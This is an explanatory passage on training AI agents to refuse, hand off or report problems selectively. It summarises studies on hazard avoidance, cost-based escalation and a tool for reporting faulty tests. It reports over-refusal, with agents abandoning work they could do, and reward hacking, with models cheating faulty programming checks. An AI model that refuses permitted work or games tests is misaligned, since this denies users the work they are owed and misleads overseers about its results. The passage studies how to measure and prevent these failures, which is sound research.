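A hazard doesn't always justify abandoning a task. If a fake login page appears while an agent is working on a computer, the agent can often close it and carry on. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built training tasks around this distinction. They took ordinary computer tasks and added hazards such as deceptive pop-ups, keeping the original goal. Their scoring rule multiplies task completion by a safety score that drops to zero if the agent triggers the hazard:

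score = completion × safety

Kang and colleagues chose demonstrations using a rule that gives a score of zero both for refusing a task that has a safe solution and for completing it unsafely. They didn't use the rule as a reinforcement learning reward, and their reinforcement learning stage used only ordinary tasks, so the study doesn't test whether the rule prevents collapse during reinforcement learning.

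They compared different sets of demonstrations over the same number of steps. OSWorld measures success on ordinary computer tasks, and OS-BLIND measures how often the agent avoids harm when a normal-looking instruction leads into a risky situation:

| Demonstrations | OSWorld success | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoiding hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
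| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Only 81 of the 2,740 demonstrations in the full set were refusals, but they accounted for most of the harm avoided. Replacing the hazard demonstrations with more refusals did not improve safety further and lowered OSWorld success by 6.5 points.

The study doesn't measure needless refusals directly. The lost OSWorld tasks could be due to refusals or ordinary mistakes, and OS-BLIND gives the same credit for a safe completion, a refusal and an accidental failure.

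### Teaching a model when to hand off

A harmful request is wrong whoever carries it out, but whether to hand off depends on the agent's chance of success and the cost of an error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) states this cost in the prompt. If a wrong decision costs R times as much as a hand-off, acting has an expected cost of R × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. Handing off costs 1, so the model should act only if:

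p > 1 − 1/R

At R = 4, the threshold is 75%, the same as under Chow's rule with a penalty of 3 and no reward for handing off.

The researchers tested models on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. The prompt also stated how often a simple rule had been right in similar cases. At R = 4, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice between acting and handing off 62.0% of the time without being told the cost, and 63.9% when the prompt stated it. Extended reasoning without the stated cost gave 61.9%, while extended reasoning with it gave 78.8%.

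Supervised training worked better still. The demonstrations showed each step of the calculation: taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by R and comparing the result with 1. After training on three datasets and six cost ratios, the model made the right choice in 100% of cases with the original wording. It also scored 100% on a fourth dataset, about film preferences, that was not used in training.

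This result shows that a model can learn to apply a cost rule, but the prompt supplied the hardest part, the chance of being right. Without the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how selective the model was. With an estimate in that range, the model would act at R = 2 or 4 and hand off at R = 8 or more, regardless of the case. That rule is often right at extreme ratios, where nearly every case calls for the same choice. At R = 4, where the cases differed more, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. An airline agent would need a real estimate of its own chance of success, perhaps from forced attempts on a copy of the database.

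When an agent has nearly stopped acting, supervised training on demonstrations of acting gives a larger gradient than reinforcement learning does. The gradient of the log-probability of acting with respect to the gate v is 1 − σ(v), which is almost 1 when the agent almost never acts, whereas the factor σ′(v) in the reward gradient is almost 0. Demonstrations could therefore restore attempts after a collapse, although the training in *Act or Escalate?* didn't start from a collapsed model.

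### Reporting a problem without abandoning the task

An agent can keep working after a hand-off. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight frontier models a tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer while they worked on nine programming tasks. The models had no extra training. The automatic checks for all nine tasks were faulty and sometimes rejected correct solutions.

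The models filed a report in 16.4% of attempts when they had only the tool, and in 26.4% when they also had a written policy against cheating on the tests. With the policy, the rate ranged from zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault.

This doesn't show how often models report a problem when they shouldn't. Gomez also had nine problems with sound checks but didn't offer the reporting tool on them, so the experiment had little chance of producing a false alarm. According to an appendix, some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports concerned problems with no catalogued fault, but it gives no count, and the main results treat all 43 of that model's reports as accurate. Anyone planning to reward hand-offs would first need to measure how often models use the tool on problems with sound checks.

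The models solved 52.5% of problems with the tool and the policy, compared with 50.6% without either, so reporting didn't replace solving the problem. With both, Gemini 3.1 Pro also submitted a correct solution in 10 of the 24 attempts in which it filed a report. In reinforcement learning, an agent could still earn the task reward after filing a report that leaves the task open, so it would have less reason to file one to avoid the work.

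### What to log during training

Four measurements would show whether an agent is learning to refuse or hand off selectively, or to do so on every task. The developer should plot each one separately from average reward, using a fixed set of tasks that the agent doesn't train on.

Coverage is the simplest measure. On the airline desk, it should be high on tasks that need a booking change and low on those where the rulebook forbids one, so a single figure for all tasks isn't enough. Refusals on benign tasks should be counted separately, preferably alongside those on the harmful version of each task, so that a general rise in caution isn't mistaken for better judgment. The count should exclude ordinary failures. Yang and colleagues classify a failure on an authorized task as over-refusal only if the agent stopped or avoided a necessary step when it could have continued safely.

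To count hand-offs on solvable tasks, the developer has to decide which tasks are solvable. For example, the developer can have a saved early version of the agent attempt each task several times, and count a task as solvable if the success rate is above the payoff threshold. The list should then stay fixed. If the developer redefined it with each new version, an agent that lost its skills would have fewer solvable tasks to hand off, and the measure could improve.

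Forced-action accuracy shows whether the agent can still do the work. The developer removes the refusal and hand-off tools, makes the agent attempt the solvable tasks on a copy of the database, and records how often it succeeds. Together the measurements distinguish three situations that average reward can confuse:

| What is happening | Coverage | Refusals and hand-offs on tasks it could do | Forced-action accuracy |
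|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns to leave hard cases alone | Falls, then settles | Stay low | Steady or rising |
| The agent gives up work it can do | Falls toward zero | Rise | Steady |
| The agent loses the skill | May not change | May not change | Falls |

Developers learn little from counting an agent's attempts once they are rare. If an agent attempts none of 100 tasks, its true rate of acting could be as high as 3% or as low as one in a million. When the choice to act depends on a few tokens, the developer can calculate the probability of acting from the model's token probabilities and see it falling long before they could detect the change by counting attempts.

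Checks must be frequent from the start. Wang and colleagues found that a small penalty eliminated rule lookups on benign requests in fewer than 50 steps, so a check every 50 steps would have missed the whole decline. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* shows that the reward gradient and the pull of the KL penalty both weaken as attempts become rare, so a late warning is of little use. The developer should also save the model often and stop training automatically when coverage on solvable tasks drops sharply. Training can then restart from an earlier version with different rewards, which is safer than correcting the rewards and waiting for a collapsed agent to start acting again.
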